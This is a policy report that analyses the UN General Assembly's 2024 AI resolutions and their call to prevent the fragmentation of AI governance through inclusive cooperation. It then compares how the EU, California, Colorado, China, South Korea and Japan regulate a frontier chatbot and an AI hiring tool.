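# Preventing the fragmentation of AI governance: the UN's case for inclusive cooperation and the evidence for it

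## What did the 2024 UN resolution say about fragmentation?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Nobody is in charge of all of it. National governments write AI rules, the European Union has passed a law for its 27 members, and international organisations publish their own principles. This arrangement can lead to fragmentation, in which rules or institutions for the same AI systems come to differ so much that they conflict, duplicate work or leave gaps.

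On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, opposed fragmentation in its first resolution on AI, A/RES/78/265, which the United States had proposed. Only one clause mentions fragmentation. Most of the resolution is about development, particularly giving poorer countries access to AI and the means to use it.

### The clause

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution asks for "inclusive international cooperation" on safeguards, practices and standards that work well and are "internationally interoperable". They are meant to encourage innovation and "prevent the fragmentation" of AI governance (*Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session*, 2024). "Interoperable" here roughly means that work done under one country's rules is usable under another's.

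The clause does not specify who should cooperate. "International" suggests states, and "inclusive" is best read as meaning all states, with developing countries able to help write the rules and equipped to do so. In paragraph 8, the Assembly lists companies, civil society, universities and technical communities alongside governments.

The resolution's fragmentation clause lists safeguards, practices and standards as things to make interoperable, but not laws. Engineers, companies and standards committees mostly produce the listed items, so the clause emphasizes the technical layer. The next paragraph partly addresses the omission by saying that "governance approaches" should be interoperable too.

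The resolution's wording also implies that cooperation will produce interoperable standards and that these standards will prevent fragmentation. Either step could fail. States might cooperate for years without agreeing on standards that engineers could use, or they might agree on good standards that national legislatures then ignore.

How strongly the Assembly asked for this depends on how a semicolon is read. The Assembly stresses the urgency of "achieving global consensus" on safe AI, and a semicolon separates that phrase from "facilitating inclusive international cooperation". The South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries, put a comma there in its analysis, which makes the cooperation look like part of the urgent task. With the semicolon, the second phrase can also be read as describing what the Assembly itself is doing. Neither reading imposes a duty on anyone.

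The resolution uses the word "fragmentation" once and does not define it or explain why it is harmful. The only reasoning nearby is that AI is developing rapidly and consensus is "therefore" urgent. The previous paragraph lists many dangers from badly designed or malicious AI, including discrimination, wider digital divides, invasions of privacy and accidents. It includes missing safeguards as a cause of harm, but not differing rules.

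According to the meeting record of the UN General Assembly (2024), the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced the resolution with a speech about deepfakes in an election year, algorithmic bias and disruption to jobs, and about AI that detects disease and predicts floods. She did not mention fragmentation. Neither the resolution nor the speech offers arguments or evidence on whether differing rules raise costs or make AI less safe.

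### Where the idea returns

UN resolutions have two parts. The preamble gives background and reasons in unnumbered paragraphs that open with words like "Recalling" or "Recognizing". The numbered paragraphs that follow, called operative paragraphs, state what the Assembly resolves, requests or recommends. The fragmentation clause is in the eighth paragraph of the preamble, so the resolution's structure places it among the reasons, not the requests.

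The phrase "internationally interoperable" appears four times in the resolution's operative part, and paragraph 7 uses similar wording about data.

| Paragraph | What should work across borders | How the Assembly put the request |
|---|---|---|
| 6(b) | Finding, classifying, testing for and reducing risks before a system goes into use | "Encouraging effective measures" |
| 6(g) | Technical tools, standards or practices, including watermarks and labels that show where content came from | "Encouraging", and for watermarks and labels only where feasible and appropriate |
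| 6(h) | Frameworks, practices and standards for training and testing AI systems, partly to reduce bias | "Facilitating" their development |
| 7 | Approaches to data governance, so that data can cross borders in a trusted way | "Urges" states to cooperate, "where feasible" |
| 8 | Safeguards, practices, standards and tools for developers, evaluators and users | "Encourages" research into how to develop them |

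These paragraphs are more concrete than the preamble, especially paragraph 6(b), which a regulator could act on. If two countries sorted risks into the same categories and tested for them in compatible ways, the results of a developer's safety tests in one country would be informative in the other. Paragraph 8 is weaker than it looks, because the Assembly encourages only research to inform the development of interoperable safeguards.

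The opening sentence of paragraph 6 applies to everything listed under it, including three of the four uses of "internationally interoperable". States are to take the listed steps "where appropriate", in line with national priorities, and while implementing their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". Paragraph 6(a) then encourages states to develop domestic frameworks in line with national and, where applicable, "subnational" policies, which leaves room for provinces and federal states to take their own approaches too.

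The Assembly asked for less fragmentation and, in the same text, accepted distinct national approaches, which are arguably its main cause. A government that wants to change nothing can point to paragraph 6. But the two requests are compatible, because interoperability only makes sense between systems that differ. The main gap is that the resolution has no criterion for telling a legitimate national difference from a harmful one. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. That is plainly a distinct national approach, and no testing standard will make it match the law of a country that protects such speech. The resolution gives no way to decide whether it also counts as fragmentation.

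### What the resolution can and cannot do

Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss matters and "make recommendations", and UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, contrasts this with Security Council decisions under Chapter VII, which can be binding. A government that ignores A/RES/78/265 therefore breaks no law. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they guide conduct without legal force. Courts sometimes treat Assembly resolutions as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation, but wording such as "encourages" and "where appropriate" gives them little evidence of an obligation.

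A note published for the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), puts the limits compactly. The resolution has goals and principles. It creates no rules, starts no process for drafting a treaty and proposes no form of international AI governance. (The UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue came later, from a separate resolution.)

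The AI resolution also has no mechanism for checking on governments. It does not ask the Secretary-General to report at the Assembly's next session on the measures states have taken, as a resolution on Islamophobia had done six days earlier. Paragraph 10 asks UN agencies to report on progress and challenges, but this concerns the agencies' own work, "within their respective mandates and resources".

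The resolution still has some uses. UNITAR notes that every UN resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, so officials can cite this one when they plan their work. Negotiators can also save time by reusing its wording, which governments have already accepted. In July 2024 the General Assembly reaffirmed the earlier resolution in resolution 78/311, a text on helping developing countries build AI capacity that China sponsored and the United States supported.

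The breadth of support for A/RES/78/265 is impressive but needs careful interpretation. The draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors. By the day of adoption there were 123, including China, which had joined after the draft was issued, but not Russia. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The President asked whether he could take it that the Assembly decided to adopt the draft, and the record shows its adoption immediately afterwards.

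Adoption without a vote means that no state forced a vote, though some may still have disagreed with parts of the text. In a note on procedure, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, collected examples from the commission's history. In one, France did not oppose sending a draft convention to the Assembly but had the record show that this "in no way prejudiced" its position on the draft. In another, a report described a decision as unanimous, but African members later said there had been no consensus on one of its paragraphs because they had entered reservations and still held them.

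When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the AI resolution, she said the United States understood technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. Mexico, which had not sponsored the text, wanted to explain its own position after the adoption. The President refused because the Assembly had moved on to another agenda item. The Mexican delegate could only put on record that Mexico had asked for the floor in time, so the record does not show what Mexico wanted to say. Thomas-Greenfield said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but the adoption procedure cannot establish that. It is safer to say that no state disliked the text enough to stop it, which is easier to achieve when states can ignore the text without consequences.

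The resolution's sixth preambular paragraph also limits it to AI systems "in the non-military domain". At the time, the United States was gathering support for a separate, non-binding declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had backed. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador said in July 2024 that some countries were considering an Assembly resolution on military AI and that China broadly supported the idea. The limit depends on how a system is used, not on its technology, so the call for interoperable safeguards applies to a hospital's use of a general-purpose model but not to an army's use of the same model.

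### Two kinds of fragmentation

"The fragmentation of the governance" of AI could mean two different things, and the Assembly did not choose between them.

One form of fragmentation is between national rules. A company that sells the same system in several countries may face a different definition of high risk, different tests and a different reporting form in each. The American Society of International Law's note describes a surge of rule-making around the time of the resolution. China issued its generative AI measures in July 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October (President Trump revoked it in January 2025), and the EU gave final approval to its AI Act in May 2024.

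The other is fragmentation between international bodies. The same note describes a "dizzying array" of initiatives. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 both had AI principles by 2019, and UNESCO followed with a recommendation on ethics in 2021. Four more initiatives followed in the last three months of 2023: a G7 code of conduct, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration from a British-hosted summit and a ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI. This mainly burdens governments, which have to decide which meetings to staff and which text to follow when the texts overlap.

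Fragmentation between national rules and fragmentation among international institutions can occur separately. National rules could fit together well if a dozen international forums all endorsed one testing standard, but a single world forum could issue principles so general that every country implemented them differently. The remedy in the clause, interoperable safeguards and standards, fits fragmentation between national rules better. The Assembly addresses overlap between institutions separately in paragraph 10, which asks UN agencies to coordinate but does not use the word "fragmentation". The rest of this report therefore focuses on differences between national rules and considers international bodies mainly for whether they reduce those differences.

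### Interoperability and its neighbours

People who want less fragmentation often want different things. Harmonisation means making the rules the same or nearly the same, like having one electrical plug design for the whole world. Interoperability means that different rules can work together, so that evidence or compliance work done under one is usable under another, like countries keeping their own sockets and travellers carrying an adapter. But an adapter doesn't change the voltage, so a hair dryer built for 120 volts will still burn out on a 230-volt supply. Similarly, a shared reporting format helps when two regulators ask for the same facts in different words, but not when one forbids what the other requires.

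Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests, audits or certificates as meeting its own requirements. For example, a customs officer might let a charger in because a foreign laboratory has already passed it as safe.

Suppose an AI developer measures how much a model helps a novice break into computer networks, and wants to release the model in two countries. If the countries' regulatory systems are interoperable, the developer can give both regulators the same test report, and each applies its own limit. Under mutual recognition, the second regulator accepts the first one's certificate without repeating the assessment. Under harmonisation, both regulators use the same test and the same limit, though each might still insist on running the test itself.

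The choice matters because of regulatory arbitrage, which is moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. Harmonisation removes the motive on the points it covers, if both countries enforce the rules equally. Interoperability leaves the motive in place, since the limits still differ. Mutual recognition can make it stronger. If one country certifies leniently and the others have promised to accept its certificates, developers have a strong reason to seek certification there first.

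The Assembly's vocabulary makes its preference for interoperability fairly clear. The resolution uses "interoperable" or "interoperability" seven times and never mentions harmonisation or mutual recognition. The closest it comes to either is in paragraph 7, which seeks "greater consistency" for data rules. National AI laws could remain very different and still be interoperable, provided that a test or audit done in one country was at least partly accepted in another.

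## Why did it treat inclusive cooperation as the remedy?

The General Assembly asked for "inclusive" cooperation without explaining why including all 193 member states would make AI rules more interoperable. The need to include them all isn't obvious, because the United States, China and the EU could agree on shared tests for AI systems among themselves, and companies elsewhere would probably follow. Most of the explanation comes from the US and Chinese officials who promoted the UN's AI resolutions, and from the UN officials and advisers who took up the subject later.

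### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems cross borders. The Assembly assumed this without stating it. The fuller version is in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the Secretary-General set up. The group pointed out that AI's minerals and training data come from all over the world and that companies deploy general-purpose models across borders.
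2. States will regulate AI anyway, each in its own way. The Assembly stated this in paragraph 6, where it accepted "distinct national" approaches.
3. Rules that states write separately will clash. The Assembly implied this by setting out to prevent fragmentation. The advisory body stated it, warning of "disconnected and incompatible" regimes.
4. Rules that a few states write will not work for the rest, who will either decline to adopt them or lack the means to apply them. The Assembly came close to stating the part about means, since it recognized that developing countries face "unique challenges in keeping pace" with AI. The part about declining comes from the advisory body.
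5. So cooperation must include all states and build the capacity of the weaker ones. The Assembly called for both.

The UN General Assembly stated its conclusion but left out much of the reasoning. The link between capacity building and compatible governance is especially loose. In the draft that became the resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the fragmentation clause shares a long preambular paragraph with a passage on developing countries, but the two make separate arguments. The draft calls consensus urgent because AI is advancing quickly, and capacity building urgent because developing countries are struggling to keep pace. The capacity building is partly meant to let those countries take part in AI governance forums. The Assembly did not write that stronger regulators in poor countries would reduce fragmentation.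 That is a charitable reconstruction, but a sensible one, because a ministry with nobody who can read a safety evaluation can't make much use of one from abroad.

### What goes wrong when rules differ

Even if separate rules clash, the harm might be small, and the resolution does not address this. The UN's fullest answer came in Geneva on 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new forum on the subject. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, listed four effects of fragmentation, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

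Gill said regulatory arbitrage weakens safety and human rights protection across borders. He added that because AI supply chains span several countries, it is hard to tell whose law applies or who is responsible when a product causes harm. Differing rules also make compliance harder, particularly for small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. Finally, states with little regulatory capacity may have to choose between a dominant framework that doesn't suit them and exclusion from data flows, trade and investment.

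Gill gave no figures or cases for any of the four problems, so his list is best read as a set of hypotheses about costs and safety. Not all of these problems need every country's cooperation. A deal among a few big markets would probably relieve most of the compliance burden. Arbitrage is the best argument for including every country, since a single country outside the deal can offer itself as a haven. However, interoperability alone would leave that country's weaker limits in place.

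The dependency of weaker states doesn't fit well on the list, because fragmentation isn't its main cause. If every government copied the EU's AI Act, fragmentation would disappear but dependency would get worse. Rival frameworks might add to dependency by making small countries choose between blocs. But the basic reason to let poorer countries help write the rules is fairness, which would apply even if every country already had the same rules.

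Two other speakers at the same session gave evidence on whether separately written rules clash. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, described a failed attempt to have an AI model match the requirements of different frameworks. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means supplying evidence such as system logs. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more positive. He said officials had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and found far more in common than gaps. The two accounts are compatible because the G7 code is voluntary and fairly general, whereas Ahmed's trouble arose at the more detailed level of individual controls that a company has to put in place. Two speeches alone would not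 be enough to support a firm conclusion, but clashes do seem more likely in detailed requirements than in principles.

### The 118 countries

The main evidence that international AI discussions leave countries out is a single figure of 118 countries, mainly in the Global South. At the Geneva session, a co-chair speaking for Costa Rica told delegates that these countries are "not meaningfully engaged" in the principal discussions of AI governance. She credited a "preliminary scientific assessment", but the figure comes from the advisory body's 2024 report.

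The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI picked seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

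The body then counted how many of the seven initiatives each UN member was party to, judging by which governments had endorsed the relevant documents. It did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as endorsement, and it left out regional initiatives. Of the 193 countries, 118 were party to none of the seven, 21 to one and 23 to two. Only the seven G7 members were party to all of them, and they had an advantage because only they can issue G7 statements.

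| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The regional pattern is stark and would remain under any reasonable change to the sample, but the total is more sensitive to what was counted. The body excluded UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions. Adding just resolution 78/265, which the whole Assembly adopted, would have left no country with a score of zero. The exclusion makes sense for a study of what happens outside the UN, but the figure doesn't show that 118 countries had no say anywhere.

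The count also shows less than the co-chair's wording suggests. Endorsing a document is different from taking part in a discussion, and a government can sign a declaration it did not help draft. By July 2026 the count was also about two years old. Most of the excluded countries do not have large AI sectors. In its slides on the report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI added that the 118 include nine of the "top-60 AI nations", without naming the ranking, so the other 51 were party to at least one initiative.

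The body argued that clubs undermine their own aims because, when a few countries set the agenda, build relationships and share information only among themselves, the approaches they develop are less likely to be compatible with everyone else's. As a sign of the imbalance, it listed topics that matter to other regions and that the major initiatives had neglected, including access to computing power and the governance of training data. It acknowledged that outsiders can join several of the clubs later, but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough.

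The idea that countries may reject workable rules because others wrote them is plausible, but the UN body argued for it without naming a country that had done so. Because the body was recommending new UN institutions, readers have more reason to want examples.

### Who wanted what in 2024

The advisory body published its count of 118 six months after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, so it cannot have influenced the negotiators. They had their own political reasons, some of which are on record.

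The US government wanted its own approach to AI to spread. According to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*, a US official told reporters that they had tried to put the definitions of trustworthiness and reliability from President Biden's October 2023 executive order into a text "which could secure agreement in the international system". The order had also directed the government to lead efforts towards a strong international framework for AI, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) traces the resolution to the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, and reports that these had already led to the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration.

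The United States already had smaller forums for spreading its ideas, so its choice of the General Assembly needs a separate explanation. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, gave two reasons: Biden wanted to restore American leadership at the UN, and the government wanted a "truly global conversation". Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, came closest to the argument about borders, writing that technology with global impact "requires global action" and that all nations should share "a common set of understandings". Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) gives a more practical reason: critics had complained that earlier AI agreements left out developing nations.

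The United States may also have wanted to protect its companies from strict European rules, but this is an inference from timing and interests, and no official quoted at the time gave it as a reason. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, eight days before the Assembly adopted the resolution. American companies had an obvious interest in keeping the European rules from becoming the world's default, and international wording about interoperability and national differences would help with that. The EU's own conduct is slight evidence against this motive, because the EU and all 27 of its members joined the United States in a statement promoting the draft, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

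A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Medicine Hat News, that the negotiations took 42 hours, on top of hundreds of hours of talks with individual countries, and that the text went through several drafts. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that American diplomats had been seeking China's support since December. According to Data Center Knowledge, an official recalled "lots of heated conversations" with rivals, including Russia and China, and said the Americans had accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested.

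Axios reported that developing countries also secured language on AI's threat to jobs and on the need for basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband. The jobs language is in paragraph 6(q), which encourages research on labour markets and support for workers. The infrastructure language is vaguer, as paragraph 4(b) refers to "digital infrastructure connectivity" but mentions neither electricity nor broadband. Elsewhere in paragraph 4, the Assembly called for training, financing and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

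Nine civil society groups, including Access Now and Privacy International, welcomed the resolution in Derechos Digitales' *Joint statement* but objected that its paragraphs on the digital divide lacked funding commitments. They also complained that states had negotiated the text outside the Assembly's usual committees, which fits poorly with the resolution's call for inclusive cooperation. The advisory body later estimated that AI capacity building needed $350 million to $1 billion a year and found no global fund of that size. One existing UN fund had opened a digital stream in 2023, which had paid for only one project, worth $250,000.

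The origin of the fragmentation clause is unknown. The draft of 11 March 2024 already contains it, and earlier drafts don't appear to be public. Neither the joint statement promoting the draft nor Sullivan's statement mentions fragmentation, though the joint statement does mention a "shared approach" to AI. Thomas-Greenfield praised the "inclusive and constructive dialogue" behind the resolution as a model, according to UN News (2024), but she was describing how states had negotiated the text, not arguing that inclusion makes rules compatible. The clause could have come from the American side or from any of the 120 or so countries that sent suggestions.

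### China's companion resolution

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, argued publicly against fragmentation, which the Americans had not done. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had drafted and more than 140 countries, including the United States, had co-sponsored. Fu said afterwards that a "fragmented approach" to AI "is not going to benefit anybody", according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. He wanted to emphasise the UN's role as the "most inclusive organization".

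Fu was concerned about at least one kind of fragmentation that the American text does not cover. The US Treasury had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that the restrictions would "divide the world" on AI standards and rules, according to ABC News. He also invoked his resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The same phrase was already in paragraph 9 of the American resolution. It may have been one of the Chinese edits that the Americans accepted, but that is a guess without the earlier drafts.

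The Chinese resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), takes up the other half of the argument, about helping poorer countries build AI capacity and take part in governance forums. Its text contains neither "fragmentation" nor "interoperable". It is slightly firmer than its predecessor in one respect, because it asks the Secretary-General to report back on the challenges that developing countries face. Fu got less than he wanted on the UN's role. The Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is much less than a central role in governing AI.

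Fu cited the widening gap between rich and poor countries and the importance of the UN as motives. China is also outside the G7 and the OECD, and has more allies in a body where every developing country has a vote. That may be another reason it preferred the UN, though this is again an inference. It does help explain how two rivals could both support inclusive cooperation while disagreeing about which barriers to remove.

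### Does taking part change a country's rules?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments will adopt compatible rules if they are heard. A government can attend every meeting, win changes to the text and still legislate as it likes.

The advisory body's own count allows a rough test. If taking part made rules compatible, the seven countries that were party to all seven initiatives should have some of the most compatible rules in the world. Yet France, Germany and Italy apply the EU's AI Act, while the US Congress had no clear path to a comprehensive AI law when the Assembly adopted its resolution. The American case is particularly awkward for the argument because the United States had the most influence over the resolution and still did not keep its own rules in line with it. It led the drafting, and the text mirrored Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked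 that order ten months after the resolution passed.

This test is crude because the seven countries might have drifted further apart without their meetings, and different laws can still be interoperable. Participation also sometimes shapes national rules, as its supporters hope. Iida told the Geneva session that Japan had based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD principles. But Japan chose to do that, and the United States did not pass a similar law despite being party to the same principles.

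Two of the UN's own claims are also in tension. It argues for inclusion on the assumption that excluded countries will decline to adopt other people's rules, but Gill worries that dependency will leave them no choice. Probably both happen, depending on how much a country needs access to a large market. A government that needs this access badly may copy a foreign law it had no part in writing, which would produce compatible rules without inclusion. The objection to that outcome is that the rules may suit the country badly, or that it cannot enforce them.

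Being heard probably matters most where countries want roughly the same thing and just need to agree on how to do it. Few governments care deeply about the layout of an incident report, so a meeting where everyone can point out problems might be enough to produce a usable form. But sometimes governments want different things. China's rules on political content and America's limits on investment in Chinese AI are deliberate policies, and neither government is likely to give them up just because it had a fair hearing. Including both governments may even backfire, by letting each change the common text so that its existing rules already comply.

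The advisory body accepted part of this objection. It wrote that representation and coordination "are not enough" and that governments also need follow-up, through peer pressure and learning from one another. This is a modest addition, since neither peer pressure nor learning gives a government much reason to change a law it likes.

The claim about capacity is stronger. A country without trained evaluators cannot check a foreign test report, whatever its politics, so training them removes a real obstacle. But training doesn't give a country a reason to cooperate. A well-staffed regulator is better able to use other countries' evidence, but also to write elaborate rules of its own.

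Whether every state has to be included depends on what the rules cover. According to the Costa Rican co-chair, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, against 13 in the rest of the world. Two governments therefore have authority over the developers of nearly nine in ten such models, and for rules on how companies build and test them, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would matter more than the signatures of the other 191 states. Rules on how AI is used depend on many more governments, because hospitals, courts and employers everywhere can use AI and answer to their own governments. The advisory body noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, even as the most advanced ones get more expensive. Developers in dozens of countries may therefore be able to build, within a few years, a capability whose developers only two countries can regulate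 today.

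## How much do AI rules differ between jurisdictions?

Comparing the requirements a product must meet in each jurisdiction is a better test of divergence than comparing legal texts, because two laws can look very different and still require the same document from a company.

Suppose a large American company trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and offers it worldwide as a chatbot. A software firm builds the same model into a tool that scores job applicants from their applications, and employers buy the tool. The developer, the software firm and the employers can each have legal duties. In December 2026 the EU imposes the most duties and Japan almost none, but the EU's rules for hiring tools don't apply yet.

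### The chatbot

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models separately from the chatbots built on them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

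The chatbot falls under the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The company must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark the chatbot's output, including text, so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

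California's closest equivalent is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A separate California law requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text.

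Colorado's rules focus more on protecting people who talk to chatbots. From 1 January 2027, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is an AI and have a protocol for responding to users at risk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. They must also protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and send the attorney general an annual report.

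China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government before launching public services that could influence public opinion, which would include a popular chatbot. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a service runs on generative AI, label its output and, for the largest models, assess and reduce safety risks. The government said it would delay fines for at least a year. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, by contrast, businesses are only asked to try to cooperate with government policy, and there are no penalties. Japan's more detailed guidelines for AI companies are voluntary.

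### The hiring tool

The AI Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk. The software firm will have to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and design the tool so that people can oversee it. Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For hiring tools, the firm does this check itself.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, a few days before the deadline. AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, employers in the EU still have to follow data protection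 and discrimination law.

Colorado also replaced its rules on AI in hiring before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law on 14 May 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law does not impose a duty of care or require annual impact assessments.

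The text of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people. A score counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The duties then follow the hiring process:

1. The software firm gives employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, along with instructions for human review.
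2. The employer tells applicants, before using the tool, that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it.
4. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The model's developer may have no duties under this law. The law exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. It also exempts a component that someone builds into a hiring tool without the component maker's knowledge. But if the developer markets the model for hiring tools, it has to supply documents too.

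California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools, under civil rights regulations in effect since October 2025. From January 2027, its privacy regulations also require notices and, with exceptions, a right to opt out, but only for tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A tool can therefore fall outside the privacy regulations if a recruiter understands its score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado defines "meaningful human review" in very similar terms, but as something a rejected applicant can request. An employer whose recruiter already reviews scores this way could have to notify Colorado applicants about the tool, while California's privacy regulations would not require notice to applicants there.

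New York City has the toughest American testing requirement for automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*).

China's generative AI measures cover services to the public, so a hiring tool sold only to employers probably falls outside them. But China's privacy law requires an impact assessment before automated decision-making and lets people refuse important decisions made by software alone. South Korea lists hiring among its "high-impact" uses, which require risk management, human oversight and explanations. In Japan, ordinary privacy and employment law applies to the tool.

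### The rules side by side

The rows for California, China, South Korea and Japan show the rules as adopted by January 2026, while the other rows cover the period up to late 2026. "Model" means the general-purpose model that the chatbot runs on.

| Jurisdiction | Legal trigger | Risk category | Duties before launch or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Supplying a model or system in the EU | Model: systemic risk. Hiring tool: high-risk | Model: documents and safety tests. Hiring tool: conformity assessment and registration, from 2 December 2027 |
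| US federal | No general AI trigger | None | None specific to AI |
| California | Model: computing power and revenue. Hiring tool: use in job decisions | "Frontier" model; "significant decision" | Model: safety plan and release report. Hiring tool: privacy risk assessment; notice from 2027 |
| Colorado | Operating a chatbot, or materially influencing a job decision | "Consequential decision" | Hiring tool: documents for employers and notice to applicants, from 2027 |
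| China | Chatbot: public service. Hiring tool: automated decisions using personal data | Services able to influence public opinion | Chatbot: security assessment and filing. Hiring tool: privacy impact assessment |
| South Korea | Supplying AI products or services | Hiring tool: "high-impact" | Hiring tool: check its status and plan for risks. Largest models: risk assessment |
| Japan | None with penalties | None | Voluntary |

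| Jurisdiction | Labels on the chatbot | Incident reporting | Main regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI notice; detectable marks, including on text | Serious incidents: model now, hiring tool from December 2027 | AI Office and national authorities | €15 million or 3% of world turnover for most breaches |
| US federal | None | None specific to AI | Agencies enforcing general law | Set by general law |
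| California | Hidden marks on images, video and audio | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Attorney general; civil rights and privacy agencies | $1 million per violation of the frontier model law |
| Colorado | AI notice, from 2027 | Annual chatbot report; none for hiring | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation of the hiring rules |
| China | Visible labels and metadata, including on text | Providers report illegal content | Cyberspace Administration | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the privacy law |
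| South Korea | AI notice and labelled output | Largest models: monitor and respond to incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, with fines initially on hold |
| Japan | Voluntary | Voluntary | No dedicated enforcer | None |

The penalties aren't directly comparable, since some apply per violation and others scale with turnover. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

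### Federal attempts to override the states

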